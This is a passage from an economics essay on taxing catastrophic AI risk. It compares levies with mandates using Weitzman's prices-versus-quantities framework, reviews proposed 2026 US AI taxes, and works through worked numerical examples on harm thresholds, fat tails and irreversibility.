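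*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) gives some theoretical support for backing a levy with audits. In its model, a company sells access to an AI system to other firms, which bear costs if the system is unsafe and so will pay more for a safer one. Auditing and fines increase the seller's investment in safety, but they also reduce the profits from adopting AI and may slow its spread. Some slowing would be part of the purpose of a levy on catastrophic risk, provided it mainly affected dangerous models.

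The levy could pay for the skilled staff that good assessments need. Faivre and Cen report that federal appropriations for 2026 gave the Center for AI Standards and Innovation up to $10m. The firm in the example would pay eighty times that for a single careful release.

### What the proposals of 2026 would tax

American politicians proposed many AI taxes in 2026. *Experts unpack proliferating AI tax proposals* (Leddy) describes the main congressional plans of that summer, and *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* (Osmonbekov, 2026) gives the bill's starting rates.

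| Proposal | Charge | Main purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Casar, Foushee and Jacobs: AI Tax and Work Protection Act | 2% of the value of tokens or 3% of AI revenue, whichever yields more | Creating jobs |
| Sanders: American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act | One-time 50% tax on large AI companies, payable in stock | Sharing AI wealth |
| Wyden: data centre excise | A tax on operators' gross receipts | Helping affected workers and communities |
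| Salinas: Data Center Community Reinvestment Act | 1 cent per kilowatt-hour at data centres above 1 megawatt | Public lands, housing, waste clean-up and infrastructure |

None of these taxes would depend on how likely a model is to cause a catastrophe. The token bill comes closest to a corrective tax, but it targets the incentive to automate jobs. According to Rep. Greg Casar's *Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers* (2026), the tax would help cancel out the tax break companies get for automating a job, and its rate would rise with unemployment. The official purpose of U.S. Congress' *AI Tax and Work Protection Act* (2026) is to tax token usage and set up a Work Protection Administration. If the $5bn in the running example were all taxable revenue, the firm would owe $150m with or without safeguards.

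In a New York Times interview excerpted on TaxProf Blog, Casar said that the bill's second measure, revenue, is there to prevent companies from gaming the definition of a token. The bill also covers downloadable models, but Casar's office says that a company deploying one would pay only if it used the model to reduce workforce costs. That rule is sensible for a tax on automation, but a criminal who downloaded a model to plan an attack would owe nothing, and the developer would owe nothing for that use.

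Thomson Reuters' *Sanders calls for tax on systemically important AI activity payable in equity* reports that Sanders's bill would cover companies with more than $200m in gross receipts from AI businesses, and that he justified it by saying that the wealth AI generates must benefit humanity. The phrase "systemically important AI activity" makes the bill sound more like a measure against catastrophe than it is. The scholars who proposed the underlying idea do claim that it would reduce risk. They write in LPE Project's *What a Tax on AI Can Teach the Left* that it would give the public, as an owner, a voice inside the largest AI companies.

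That voice could affect the decision to use safeguards even though the tax does not price risk. With half the shares in the running example, the public would receive $2.5bn from a release without safeguards but expect $8bn of harm. With safeguards, it would receive $2bn and expect $0.8bn of harm. A public fund that voted in the public's interest would therefore insist on the safeguards, while the private shareholders would prefer to skip them. The result would depend on how much control the fund had and whether its managers considered more than the share price.

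The data centre taxes address local costs and lost jobs. According to the Senate Finance Committee (2026) white paper behind Wyden's plan, the plan will not end data centre development and will provide money for the communities and workers most affected. Supporters of a compute tax are often concerned about jobs too. Simon Johnson, a Nobel laureate in economics quoted in a critical Cato Institute (2026) article, calls such a tax a sensible way to slow automation.

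Ramzanali's survey of 34 taxes includes charges on electricity, chips, data, robotaxis and layoffs, but none on dangerous capabilities. Their stated aims are to raise revenue, make data centres bear the costs they impose on communities, discourage layoffs and speculative investment, and check concentrated power. Brookings' *Future tax policy* treats token taxes as a kind of sales tax on consumers and would exempt businesses, so that the tax does not discourage them from using AI in production. A levy on risk, by contrast, is meant to change what developers produce. Faivre and Cen come closest to a tax on catastrophic risk, but the windfall taxes they suggest would raise money from the riskiest industry without rewarding the safer firms in it.

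Some academics support corrective taxes on AI. Avi-Yonah (2025), in *Can Tax Policy Help Us Control Artificial Intelligence?*, proposes using tax incentives to limit copyright infringement and "hallucinations", the false statements that models present as fact. Unlike engineered epidemics, these harms happen often enough for officials to count.

Gordon and Patel, in *AI Tax Debate Misses The Threat That's Already Here*, complain that the debate turned to which tax to adopt before lawmakers had said what they wanted to achieve. The goal matters because a tax meant to raise revenue should fall on something taxpayers cannot easily reduce, whereas a levy meant to reduce risk collects less as it succeeds. In the running example, a successful levy would collect $0.8bn instead of $8bn, and the $7.2bn difference would be the harm prevented.

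### Why AI risk is harder to tax than carbon

Weil used to advocate a carbon tax but doubts that the same approach would work for AI. In *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*, an AXRP podcast interview, he gives two reasons why taxes suit climate change. Flood victims cannot sue successfully because they cannot show whose emissions caused the flood, and officials can measure emissions in tons, knowing that any two tons emitted at the same time do the same damage. By contrast, a victim of harm from AI may well be able to identify the system responsible, and two models of the same size can differ greatly in danger depending on how carefully their developers built them. Weil wants the law to tax misalignment (a system's pursuit of aims its developers did not intend) rather than AI in general, and sees liability as a way to do so.

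As Weil acknowledges, economists also disagree about how much harm a ton of carbon dioxide does. A carbon tax can therefore be too high or too low, but it still rewards everyone who emits less. A tax on compute or tokens does not reward every developer that reduces risk, because a developer can make its model much safer without using less of either. Weil's argument is very strong against taxing compute or tokens, but weaker against a charge on assessed danger, which depends on whether officials can estimate risk well enough before release.

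Weil thinks regulators cannot estimate the risk well enough to tax it, and adds that if they could, they might simply decide which models to allow. But the other instruments need estimates too. Legislators who require $1bn of safeguards against an $800bn catastrophe are implicitly assuming that the safeguards lower its probability by at least 0.125 percentage points. A court applying a negligence standard has to make much the same judgment. Under strict liability, the developer estimates the risk beforehand and the court measures the harm after it happens, but this works only for harm that the developer can pay for. To cover larger catastrophes, Weil proposes punitive damages after smaller accidents, which would require a jury to estimate how much worse things might have gone.

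Weil concedes that the numbers in this formula are hard to estimate, but argues that juries can make large errors as long as those errors are not biased in one direction, because developers respond to what they expect to pay on average. The same argument applies to tax assessors. Weil also argues that detailed regulation requires even more knowledge, since officials must know both how large the risks are and what to do about them. A levy, like liability, lets developers decide what to do about the risks.

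Liability still has the advantage of better evidence, because an accident shows something about how a system fails. But a levy can be charged before any accident, which matters because the first one might be the catastrophe itself. An insurer that sets a premium before release has to estimate the risk just as a tax assessor would, so requiring insurance would shift the estimate to a private company without removing the need for it.

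The main difficulty is how wrong officials' estimates could be in practice. In the running example, the highest estimate that still produces the right decision is 36 times the lowest. That is a wider margin for error than most taxes allow, but two competent experts could easily disagree by a factor of a hundred about the chance that a particular model will cause a catastrophe.

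## Prices versus quantities: when a levy beats a mandate

Officials who set a levy on AI risk know neither the probability of a catastrophe nor what caution will cost each developer. In the standard economic comparison of charges with direct orders, the uncertainty about cost is the one that matters. That comparison comes from the economist Martin Weitzman's 1974 paper *Prices vs. Quantities*, which asks whether a planner should tell a firm how much to produce or set a price and let the firm decide. Weitzman found little in economic theory to justify most economists' vague preference for prices, which large companies hardly ever use to run their own divisions.

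A mandate is a quantity instrument because it legally requires an AI developer to take a fixed amount of caution. The corresponding price instrument is a levy that falls by a fixed sum for each extra unit of caution the developer takes.

### Weitzman's model

Let *q* be the amount of caution, which could mean more testing, a longer delay or tighter limits on who may use a model. *C*(*q*) is what it costs the developer, including lost profits, and *B*(*q*) is the harm it prevents for everyone else. Each further unit costs more than the last and prevents less harm. The best amount is therefore the one at which *C*′(*q*) = *B*′(*q*), where *C*′(*q*) is the cost of one more unit and *B*′(*q*) is the harm that unit prevents.

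If officials know both curves, the choice of instrument makes no difference. They can order the best amount or set a levy that falls by *C*′ per unit at that amount. Under the levy, the developer will choose that amount because going further would cost more than it would save.

Suppose instead that officials must commit themselves before anyone knows exactly what caution costs, and that the developer finds out afterwards and then acts. Let *q̂* be the mandate that is best on average. Near *q̂*, Weitzman treats both marginal values as straight lines:

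marginal cost = *m* + α + *C*″(*q* − *q̂*)

marginal harm avoided = *m* + β + *B*″(*q* − *q̂*)

The marginal cost and marginal benefit lines have the same expected height *m* at the best mandate *q̂*, because otherwise a slightly different mandate would be better. α and β are surprises that average zero. *C*″ is positive and measures how fast marginal cost rises. *B*″ is negative and measures how fast the benefit of another unit falls, so a large negative *B*″ means a steep harm curve.

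Under the mandate, the developer takes *q̂* units whatever α turns out to be. Under the levy, the best rate is *m* per unit, and the developer adds caution until its marginal cost reaches *m*:

*q* − *q̂* = −α/*C*″

It takes less caution when caution is dearer than expected and more when it is cheaper. Replacing the mandate with the levy changes society's net gain, *B* − *C*, by

(β − α)(*q* − *q̂*) + ½(*B*″ − *C*″)(*q* − *q̂*)²

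and substituting the developer's choice turns this into

α²/(2*C*″) + *B*″α²/(2*C*″²) − αβ/*C*″

The last step is to average over the surprises. The average of α² is σ², the variance of marginal cost. If the two surprises are independent, αβ averages zero, which leaves the advantage of the price over the quantity:

Δ = σ²(*B*″ + *C*″)/(2*C*″²)

The levy is better than the mandate if Δ is positive, which happens when marginal cost rises faster than marginal benefit falls. More uncertainty about cost widens the gap between the two instruments but does not change which one is better.

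### Gentle and steep harm curves

Suppose a developer's marginal cost of caution, in millions of dollars, is 2*q* + α, where α is equally likely to be +2 or −2, so *C*″ is 2 and σ² is 4. The next unit of caution avoids 15 − *q* of harm if the harm curve is gentle and 50 − 8*q* if it is steep. I chose these invented curves so that with both, the best mandate is 5 units and the best levy falls by $10m for each unit of caution.

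| Harm curve | Best caution if costs are high or low | Caution under the levy | Caution under the mandate | Average loss, levy | Average loss, mandate | Δ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gentle (*B*″ = −1) | 4.33 or 5.67 | 4 or 6 | 5 | $0.17m | $0.67m | 0.5 |
| Steep (*B*″ = −8) | 4.8 or 5.2 | 4 or 6 | 5 | $3.2m | $0.2m | −3 |

The losses are relative to the best level of caution at each cost. On the gentle curve, the developer should adjust a good deal when its costs change, and the levy makes it adjust slightly too much. On the steep curve, it should barely adjust, but under the levy it adjusts exactly as much as on the gentle curve, because the levy does not reflect the curve's steepness.

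With these cost figures, Δ equals 1 + *B*″/2, so the levy can outperform the mandate by at most $1m but can underperform it by any amount. Weitzman thought this asymmetry would lead many planners to prefer quantities when they were unsure of the slopes. One of his examples is an emergency rescue that needs a certain number of aircraft. Ordering airlines to supply them is inefficient, since some could do so more cheaply than others, but it is better than offering a price and getting too few planes.

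The slope of the cost curve also matters. If marginal cost rises very steeply, the developer takes nearly the same amount of caution under a levy as under a mandate. If it is almost flat, a small unexpected change in cost produces a large change in caution under a levy, which is dangerous unless the harm curve is even flatter.

### Why uncertainty about harm drops out

Δ does not depend on how uncertain the harm is. The developer pays only its own costs and the levy, so it takes the same amount of caution even if the harm to other people differs from what officials expected. Suppose each unit of caution turns out to avoid $3m more harm than expected. The developer still takes 5 units under the mandate and 4 or 6 under the levy. Compared with the mandate, the levy avoids $3m less of this extra harm when the developer takes 4 units and $3m more when it takes 6, and these differences cancel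 on average. Both instruments now produce too little caution, by the same amount on average.

Adar and Griffin (1976), in *Uncertainty and the Choice of Pollution Control Instruments*, found that taxes, standards and auctioned pollution rights give the same expected surplus when only the damage is uncertain. A hundredfold disagreement about the chance of an AI catastrophe is therefore a serious problem for a levy and an equally serious one for a mandate.

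### When the most dangerous models are the costliest to hold back

The cancellation fails if caution tends to be expensive for the same models for which it prevents the most harm. The average of αβ is then positive. This average is the covariance of the two surprises, and it adds a term to the formula:

Δ = σ²(*B*″ + *C*″)/(2*C*″²) − cov/*C*″

Suppose that when marginal cost is $2m above its expected value, the marginal harm avoided is $1m above its own, and that when marginal cost is $2m below, the harm avoided is $1m below. The covariance is then 2, which lowers Δ by $1m. On the gentle curve, Δ falls from $0.5m to −$0.5m, so the mandate becomes the better choice. When costs are high, the ideal amount of caution is now 4.67 units instead of 4.33, but the levy still leads the developer to take only 4.

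*Correlated Uncertainty and Policy Instrument Choice* (Stavins, 1996) applies this footnote of Weitzman's to environmental policy. A flat harm curve is normally the best case for a tax, but it doesn't guarantee that a tax is better either. In the example, with *B*″ at zero, any covariance above 2 would make Δ negative. *A Note on Correlated Uncertainty and Hybrid Environmental Policies* (Stranlund, 2015) likewise finds that constant marginal damage is neither necessary nor sufficient for a tax to be the best policy when the uncertainties are correlated.

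Analyses of pollution control can often reasonably ignore the covariance between its costs and benefits. Kaplow and Shavell (2002), in *On the Superiority of Corrective Taxes to Quantity Regulation*, argue that the way a pollutant affects the human body has little to do with which methods of controlling it are feasible. For AI, the costs and benefits of caution look much more closely linked. If a model turns out to be unexpectedly good at biology, delaying its release costs the developer more in lost sales to drug companies, but it also keeps a more dangerous tool away from people who would misuse it. A flat levy would then lead the developer to be less cautious with that model in particular, which is an argument for a mandate.

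This is an inference from how the models work, and no one has measured the covariance. It is most convincing when caution means delaying, restricting or withholding a model. The cost of securing a data centre depends much less on what the model inside it can do. A more capable model might even make some safeguards cheaper by helping to build them, and the covariance could then be negative, which would favour the levy. Only differences that officials did not foresee matter here, because they can set a higher levy for a model they already know from testing to be dangerous.

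### How well the other premises fit AI

The model's straight lines are an approximation, which Weitzman justifies by assuming that uncertainty in marginal cost is small. A developer may have only a few, widely spaced options. In the running example, the firm either installs the safeguards or doesn't. A duty to install them and a levy equal to expected harm would lead to different decisions only if the safeguards cost between $4.2bn and $5bn. The firm would then release its AI model under the duty but withhold it under the levy.

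Officials may also misjudge how strongly developers respond to a levy. Weitzman extends the formula to this case by multiplying *B*″ by 1 + δ², where δ is the standard deviation of the response divided by its average. For the gentle curve, Δ becomes 0.5 − 0.5δ². The levy loses its advantage once δ reaches 1, which is quite possible for a tax that no government has tried.

A more practical difficulty is that nobody has a unit for measuring caution. Weitzman notes that prices may be at a great disadvantage if measuring output on a continuous scale is expensive but a pass-fail test is cheap. His example is open-pit mining, where it is hard to record how much pollutant seeps into the ground but fairly easy to check that a mine has adopted a given technology. An inspector can similarly check whether a developer has encrypted its model's parameters, but would struggle to tell 4 units of caution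 from 6. Kang's *Prices vs. Quantities* (2026) cites Glaeser and Shleifer's related argument that quantity restrictions make violations easier to detect.

But a duty to install a technology does not fix *q* either, because two companies can install the same kind of filter and let very different numbers of dangerous requests through. A mandate therefore holds *q* less steady in practice than the formula assumes. A cheap test is useful only if passing it is related to safety.

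The model also has a single firm. With *n* similar firms whose caution adds up to one total, Weitzman's result becomes

Δ = σ²/(2*C*″) + [*B*″σ²/(2*C*″²)] × [ρ + (1 − ρ)/*n*]

where ρ is the correlation between the firms' marginal costs and *C*″ describes their combined cost curve. Surprises at different firms partly cancel, so total caution varies less under a levy, and the levy also shifts the work to the firms that can do it most cheaply. With five firms and unrelated costs, Δ on the steep curve rises from −3 to 0.2. With a correlation of 0.5, it is −1.4. The leading AI companies use similar chips and methods and compete for the same customers, so their costs probably move together.

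Developers' caution may not add up in this way. Four careful laboratories do not make up for a fifth that releases a model able to help someone build a pathogen. If each model poses a separate risk, the single-firm formula applies to each developer, and having more developers does not strengthen the case for a levy.

Who faces the price can matter as well. According to *Rationed price controls and "prices versus quantities"*, *More on Prices vs. Quantities* (Laffont, 1977) considers a price announced to consumers, who then determine output. Uncertainty about benefits would now affect the comparison between prices and quantities, because the people who receive the benefits would be choosing how much to buy. This approach makes sense for a private good, such as the reliability of an AI agent that a business buys for its own use. It is much less relevant to catastrophic risk, because caution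 benefits the general public, who cannot each buy the amount they want.

Finally, the comparison assumes that the regulator cannot revise its choice for a while. Weitzman says that the comparison becomes irrelevant if planners can adjust continually and firms respond at once. In *Prices or Quantities Dominate Banking and Borrowing*, a later article on tradeable pollution permits, Weitzman (2018) has in mind a regulatory cycle of perhaps five to ten years. Several generations of AI models could be released and replaced in that time, so the assumption fits AI policy well.

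Kaplow and Shavell object that a state need not leave a bad tax rate in place. The state learns something about firms' costs from how they respond to the tax and can then correct the rate, whereas firms complying with a mandate reveal nothing about their costs. This is a good argument for taxing a pollutant that does a little damage every week. It is weaker for catastrophic risk, because a catastrophe might be the first sign that the rate was too low.

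### A levy that follows the harm curve

Kaplow and Shavell's main objection is that Weitzman's comparison uses a needlessly crude levy, which falls by the same amount for every unit of caution even when some units prevent more harm than others. A state could instead publish a schedule under which the developer always pays the expected harm that remains. The ideal levy in the running example, $8bn without safeguards and $0.8bn with them, is such a schedule.

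On the steep curve, the next unit of caution would cut the levy by $(50 − 8*q*)m instead of $10m. The developer would then take the best amount of caution in both cases, 4.8 units when costs were high and 5.2 when they were low. The result would be $0.2m better than under the mandate, instead of $3m worse. On the gentle curve, it would be $0.67m better.

The state can set this schedule knowing only the expected harm at each level of caution, but to find the best mandate or flat rate it must also know how likely each of the firm's possible costs is. Kaplow and Shavell show that if harm and costs are unrelated, a levy equal to expected harm does as well as a benevolent dictator who knows the firm's costs but not the true harm. They therefore reject the common belief that a mandate offers better protection when the harm is uncertain.

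Weitzman recognised that such schedules were possible but left them out because complicated instructions have drawbacks. Kaplow and Shavell reply that taxpayers already look up their income tax in a table, and a company that trains frontier models could handle a schedule too. The harder problem for AI is placing the company on the schedule, because somebody still has to measure its caution.

The gain from solving that problem also shrinks as the harm curve steepens. With Weitzman's linear marginal costs and benefits, the schedule beats the mandate by σ²/[2(*C*″ − *B*″)], which approaches zero as *B*″ becomes more negative. If the curve is very steep, a state could therefore put great effort into measuring caution precisely and do little better than with a well-chosen minimum.

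Correlation between the developer's costs and the harm is a bigger problem for the schedule. Kaplow and Shavell accept that the best schedule would then be somewhat different, because the developer's choice reveals its costs and therefore gives information about the harm, but they maintain that it would still be superior to a mandate. This is true with the covariance of 2 used above. A schedule that follows average harm only ties with the mandate, but one adjusted for the correlation beats it by about $0.17m on the gentle curve.

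Now suppose that when marginal cost rises or falls by $2m, the marginal harm avoided rises or falls by $3m. The best amount of caution is then 5.33 units when costs are high and 4.67 when they are low, so the developer should be more careful when care is more expensive. No levy schedule based on caution alone can achieve this, because under any such schedule a developer will never choose more caution when its costs are higher. The best the state can do is make caution the same in both cases, which is a mandate. Kaplow and Shavell's claim holds only in the sense that a mandate is an extreme levy that charges nothing for compliance and a prohibitive amount for anything less.

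This reversal requires the marginal harm avoided to change by more than the marginal cost. That is plausible for a catastrophic capability, because the harm would fall on millions of people while the developer would give up only its own profits. An unexpected jump in a model's ability to design pathogens could multiply the expected harm by ten without increasing the model's sales nearly as much.

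### Guarding against the worst case

Officials may not know the covariance. Kang considers a regulator that knows the average harm avoided per unit of caution and the probability of each cost, but not how that harm and the cost are related, and wants the best result it can guarantee. In Weitzman's setting, with a constant marginal benefit, the regulator should set a fixed minimum of caution and offer no reward for exceeding it, even though it is free to choose any schedule.

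The earlier cost figures show why. Suppose each unit of caution avoids $10m of harm on average. If harm and costs are unrelated, the flat levy produces an average net gain of $26m and the 5-unit mandate produces $25m. In the worst case for the levy, each unit avoids $20m of harm when caution is expensive and nothing when it is cheap. The mandate's average net gain is still $25m, but the levy's falls to $16m because the developer cuts back when caution is valuable.

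Kang's main model concerns people who consume different amounts of a good that benefits others. The best policy is either a minimum level of consumption or a uniform subsidy, depending on what the regulator knows. Kang extends the reasoning to goods that harm others. If the regulator does not know how harm per unit varies with demand, or knows that the keenest consumers do more harm per unit, the best policy is a ceiling on consumption. If the keenest consumers do less harm per unit, the best policy is a uniform tax equal to the average harm. The AI developers with the most to gain from pushing capabilities further may well have the most dangerous models, which would favour a ceiling.

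Among users, the pattern may be reversed. A business that processes millions of documents is probably much less dangerous per token than someone who needs a few conversations about a pathogen. Kang's result would then favour a uniform charge on use, even though it would hardly deter the person asking about a pathogen. Unlike a developer's safeguards, the regulator in the model cannot respond to what people ask, only to how much they use.

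A regulator that planned for the worst case would give up $1m in the example to insure against a relation between harm and cost that may not exist. Kang acknowledges that the result applies only to a regulator that has little information and cares solely about the guarantee. The regulator also has to know the average harm avoided per unit, which is the quantity in dispute for AI. With the cost figures used here, the best minimum is proportional to that average, so two officials whose estimates differed by a factor of a hundred would set minimums that differed by the same factor.

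## How steep the harm curve is and what uncertainty does to it

Weitzman's formula favours a mandate over a levy when the harm curve is steep, and the curve for catastrophes seems steep. If an AI model below some level of capability is a nuisance and a model above it can help to kill millions, it seems obvious that a government should forbid developers to exceed that level instead of charging them for each increase in capability. In climate policy, Pizer (2003), in *Climate Change Catastrophes*, describes a similar "gut instinct" among those most worried about warming that damage rises sharply beyond some threshold. Pizer suggests that such a threshold could explain why negotiators kept returning to limits on emissions when most economic studies favoured taxes.

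The argument for a limit holds only if harm jumps at some level of capability, officials know roughly where that level is, and whatever they limit tracks capability. If any of these conditions fails, the expected harm, as officials can estimate it, may rise quite smoothly even if the catastrophe itself would be terrible and abrupt.

### Large harm and steep harm

Pizer's damage figures show that harm can be large without being steep. In the basic version of the climate model, 3°C of warming costs 1.3% of world output and 6°C costs 4.9%. Tripling the overall level of damage raises these losses to 3.8% and 13.5%. Tripling the exponent in the damage formula instead, from 2 to 6, makes the curve much steeper. The loss at 3°C stays at 1.3%, but the loss at 6°C rises to 45.4%.

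The size of the expected harm determines how high a levy or how strict a mandate should be. The choice between the two depends on how fast marginal harm changes as capability increases. If every extra unit of capability did the same $100bn of expected harm, that would be a reason to set a very high levy, but not to prefer a mandate.

### A jump at an unknown level

Suppose that capability runs from 0 to 100, and that the harm a developer causes jumps from zero to $1,000bn at some point on that scale. These figures are invented, like the earlier ones. The mandate is now a cap on capability, and the levy is a charge for each unit of capability.

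If officials know that harm jumps at 50, they should set the cap just below 50. A levy would be a poor substitute, because a developer with unexpectedly high profits might pay it and exceed 50.

If officials have no idea where the jump is, every point is equally likely. Each extra unit of capability then has a 1% chance of crossing the jump, so it adds $10bn of expected harm. Because marginal harm is constant, the steepness argument for a mandate no longer applies. A levy of $10bn per unit is correct at every level, so the developer, which knows its own costs, will choose the best level of capability.

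Now suppose officials believe the jump lies between 40 and 60 units and is most likely at 50, with the probability falling in a straight line to zero on either side (a triangular distribution). The marginal harm curve is then steep, rising by $10bn with each unit from zero at 40 units to $100bn at 50.

To compare the instruments, the formula from the previous section can be rewritten for a cap on capability:

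Δ = σ²(*b* − *d*)/(2*b*²)

where *b* is how fast the developer's marginal profit falls as capability rises, *d* is how fast marginal harm rises, and σ² is the variance of marginal profit. Suppose that at 41 units officials expect another unit to earn the developer $10bn, that this figure falls by $2bn with each unit, and that it may turn out $1bn higher or lower than they expect. The best cap is 41 units under both beliefs, and the best levy is $10bn per unit.

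| Belief about the jump | Marginal harm at 41 units | Rise in marginal harm per unit | Levy's average advantage over the cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anywhere from 0 to 100, all equally likely | $10bn | zero | $0.25bn |
| Between 40 and 60, most likely at 50 | $10bn | $10bn | −$1bn |

At 41 units, the chance that the developer has already passed the jump is 41% under the first belief and 0.5% under the second. The first belief, which implies far more expected harm, favours the levy.

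A cap can be better than a levy even when officials know only roughly where the jump in harm lies. If the possible range is 2*w* units wide and probability rises in a straight line to a peak in the middle, marginal harm rises by $1,000bn/*w*² with each unit up to that peak. With this developer's profits, the cap is better as long as the range is narrower than about 45 units. If the jump were $10,000bn, marginal harm would rise ten times as fast, and the cap would be better for any triangular distribution that fits on the scale. But if every point in the range is equally likely, marginal harm is constant, so a larger jump only raises the levy.

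Experience would change these beliefs. If developers safely reached 50 units, officials who had started with no idea where the jump was would know that it was in the remaining 50. Expected marginal harm would then be $20bn per unit, and after 90 safe units it would be $100bn. Because expected marginal harm would still be constant over the remaining range, officials should raise the levy rather than replace it with a cap. This assumes that they would notice the jump. A dangerous model might be on sale for a year before anyone misused it, so a year without misuse would be weak evidence of safety.

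### Beyond the most likely point

With the triangular belief, marginal harm falls after 50 units because the developer has probably passed the jump. It is back to $50bn at 55 units and zero at 60. Weitzman's comparison assumes that the best mandate lies where marginal profit equals marginal harm, but past the peak that can be the worst place to set it.

Suppose capability is much more valuable than before, so that marginal profit is $50bn at 55 units and still falls by $2bn per unit. Marginal profit and marginal harm are then equal at 55. One unit further on, marginal profit is $48bn and marginal harm is only $40bn, so society would gain by continuing. One unit back, marginal profit is $52bn and marginal harm is $60bn, so society would also have gained by stopping earlier. The formula would give the levy an advantage of $1.5bn, but only because the developer's stopping point varies under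 a levy, and any movement away from 55, the worst point, is an improvement.

Officials would have to compare whole outcomes instead of slopes. Here the choice is between stopping at about 47 units and continuing to 80, where another unit would earn nothing. Continuing is about $333bn better, provided the later profits would survive the catastrophe. A developer's profits might survive a $1,000bn disaster, but hardly one that ended civilisation. For a catastrophe of that kind, the part of the curve beyond the peak is of little practical use, and officials would mainly have to decide how far below the jump to stop.

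### A cap on something other than the danger

Even a jump at a known level is hard to avoid if officials can limit only a proxy. Suppose the jump is known to be at 50 units of capability, but the law caps training compute. Depending on the developer's algorithms, a cap intended to hold it to 50 units might result in anything from 30 to 70, with every value equally likely. Each one-unit loosening of the cap then adds a 1-in-40 chance of crossing the jump, or $25bn of expected harm. The harm curve for compute is therefore flat over that whole range, even though the curve for capability jumps at 50 units.

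To rule out a catastrophe, officials would have to aim for 30 units, which would make most developers stop far short of the danger. Pizer points out the same problem with limits on carbon dioxide emissions. Nobody knows exactly how much warming a given amount of emissions will cause, so a limit that is safe in the worst case is too strict in most others. A tax high enough to prevent a catastrophe would also be too high in most cases.

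A rule that blocks models at a tested level of capability would track danger more closely than a compute limit, and Amodei now prefers such a rule. Test errors would still make the threshold imprecise, but probably by much less than 20 units either way.

### What the climate models found

Pizer (1997), in *Prices vs. Quantities Revisited*, compared carbon taxes with tradable emission permits in a model of the world economy with uncertain growth, costs and climate. The best tax produced a net gain of $337bn and the best permit system $69bn. In the estimates for 2010, the marginal cost of cutting emissions rose by about $5.40 per ton with each further billion tons cut, while the marginal benefit fell by about a tenth of a cent per ton.

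The benefit curve was so flat because the damage depends on the carbon dioxide accumulated in the air, and emissions of about 10 billion tons of carbon a year changed a stock of 760 billion tons only slightly. Newell and Pizer (1998), in *Regulating Stock Externalities Under Uncertainty*, extended Weitzman's theory to such pollutants and found that quantity limits are better only when the stock should stabilise quickly. This reason for preferring a tax does not carry over well to AI, because a single training run can produce a model far more capable than any before it.

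The climate case for a tax is not entirely settled either. Karp and Traeger, in *Taxes Versus Quantities Reassessed*, quote Weitzman's 2018 advice that a fixed price is best for carbon dioxide because the marginal benefit curve is so flat. They object that a clean invention lowers not only the cost of cutting emissions but also future emissions, and therefore the damage that another ton would do. The costs and benefits of cutting emissions then fall together, and this correlation favours a quantity limit over a tax.

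Critics of Pizer's first result said that it ignored catastrophes, so the 2003 paper added them. It made damage depend on warming divided by 3°C, raised to a power. With an exponent of 2, the best tax gained $138bn and the best quantity limit gained $20bn. With an exponent of 12, warming does almost no damage below 3°C and destroys the economy above about 4°C. Each instrument then gained more than $34 trillion, and the quantity limit gained more than $600bn more than the tax, a difference of less than 2% of the total.

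The two instruments performed equally well at an exponent of 6, where 6°C of warming costs nearly half of world output. At higher exponents the quantity limit was better, but never by more than 10%. Its advantage was small partly because both policies prevented the catastrophe, and the gain from doing so was far larger than any difference in efficiency. Pizer concludes that "catastrophe avoidance is much more important than efficient catastrophe avoidance." The limit also applied to emissions instead of temperature, so it had to be too strict in most cases.

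These simulations favoured quantity controls in one respect, because they placed the threshold at a known 3°C. When Pizer made the threshold uncertain, with a 95% chance of lying between 3°C below and 9°C above the pre-industrial temperature, the expected damage curve rose more gradually and looked much like the one with an exponent of 2.

Pizer's simulations favoured the tax in another respect. The best tax in the catastrophic case rose from $35 per ton of carbon in 2010 to more than $500 by 2060, and it held warming below 4°C in every scenario the model considered. Pizer concedes that a real tax might not guarantee this. The doubt is more serious for AI, because a developer that expects to dominate the industry if it wins a race might pay almost any levy. If the levy failed to stop that developer, the gap between the instruments could be far more than 10%.

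### Fat tails

The size of the jump is uncertain, as is its location. A probability distribution has a fat tail if the probability of extreme outcomes falls only slowly as they get worse. Weitzman (2009), in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, argues that such tails are hard to avoid for disasters outside past experience, because no finite set of observations can show how often the worst ones happen. Under common assumptions about how people value consumption, the expected loss then has no limit unless the analyst imposes one, for example by putting a value on the survival of civilisation. Weitzman calls this the dismal theorem.

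The theorem supports caution, but it does not show whether taxes or quantity limits are better. Suppose there is a 1% chance that the jump in the example would cost $1,000,000bn, which is several years of world output, and a 99% chance that it would cost $1,000bn. The expected cost is about $11,000bn. If the jump is equally likely to be at any point, expected marginal harm is still the same for every unit, but it rises from $10bn to $110bn. The correct levy is then eleven times as high, enough to stop the developer far short of 41 units, but a levy is still as good an instrument as before. If the expected loss had no limit, the correct levy would be infinite and the correct cap would be zero, and both would have the same effect.

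William Nordhaus, who built the climate model that Pizer adapted, pointed out in reply that the theorem contains no policies. *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* (Nordhaus, 2010) uses the example of an asteroid. The worst impacts may dominate the expected loss, but if nothing can prevent them, they do not affect what a government should do. The decision depends on how much a policy changes the tail.

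The same reasoning applies to a choice between two policies. If a levy and a cap leave the same chance of the worst outcome, that outcome doesn't affect the comparison, however bad it is. If the cap lowers the probability of a $1,000,000bn catastrophe by one in a million more than the levy does, that difference is worth $1bn, four times the levy's advantage in the table. A fat tail therefore makes small differences in control very valuable. It favours mandates only if they control the tail better, which they may not do if officials cap a loose proxy or don't know where the danger begins.

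Nordhaus also thought that the theorem needed stronger assumptions than Weitzman acknowledged, and concluded in *The Economics of Tail Events with an Application to Climate Change* (Nordhaus, 2011) that no universal rule determines when cost-benefit analysis applies. Weitzman argued only that economists should stop presenting its results as precise, not that they should abandon it. On either view, a regulator that sets a levy or a cap on AI risk should expect the figure to depend heavily on guesses about the worst cases.

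### Harm that nobody can undo

A developer cannot recall a model once people have downloaded it, but it can withhold a model now and release it later. This makes waiting valuable if the developer will learn something in the meantime.

In the running example, releasing the model with safeguards brings society $3.2bn. Suppose that waiting a year would cost $0.5bn in lost earnings but would reveal for certain whether this model, with its safeguards, would cause the catastrophe. In 999 cases out of 1,000 it would not, and society gains $3.5bn. In the remaining case the firm withholds the model and loses the $1bn it spent on safeguards. The average is about $3.5bn, so the firm should wait even though an immediate release would pass an ordinary cost-benefit test. Waiting is worthwhile if it costs less than about $0.8bn. If the firm could withdraw the model before it did any harm, it could release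 at once, learn from experience and avoid the cost of waiting.

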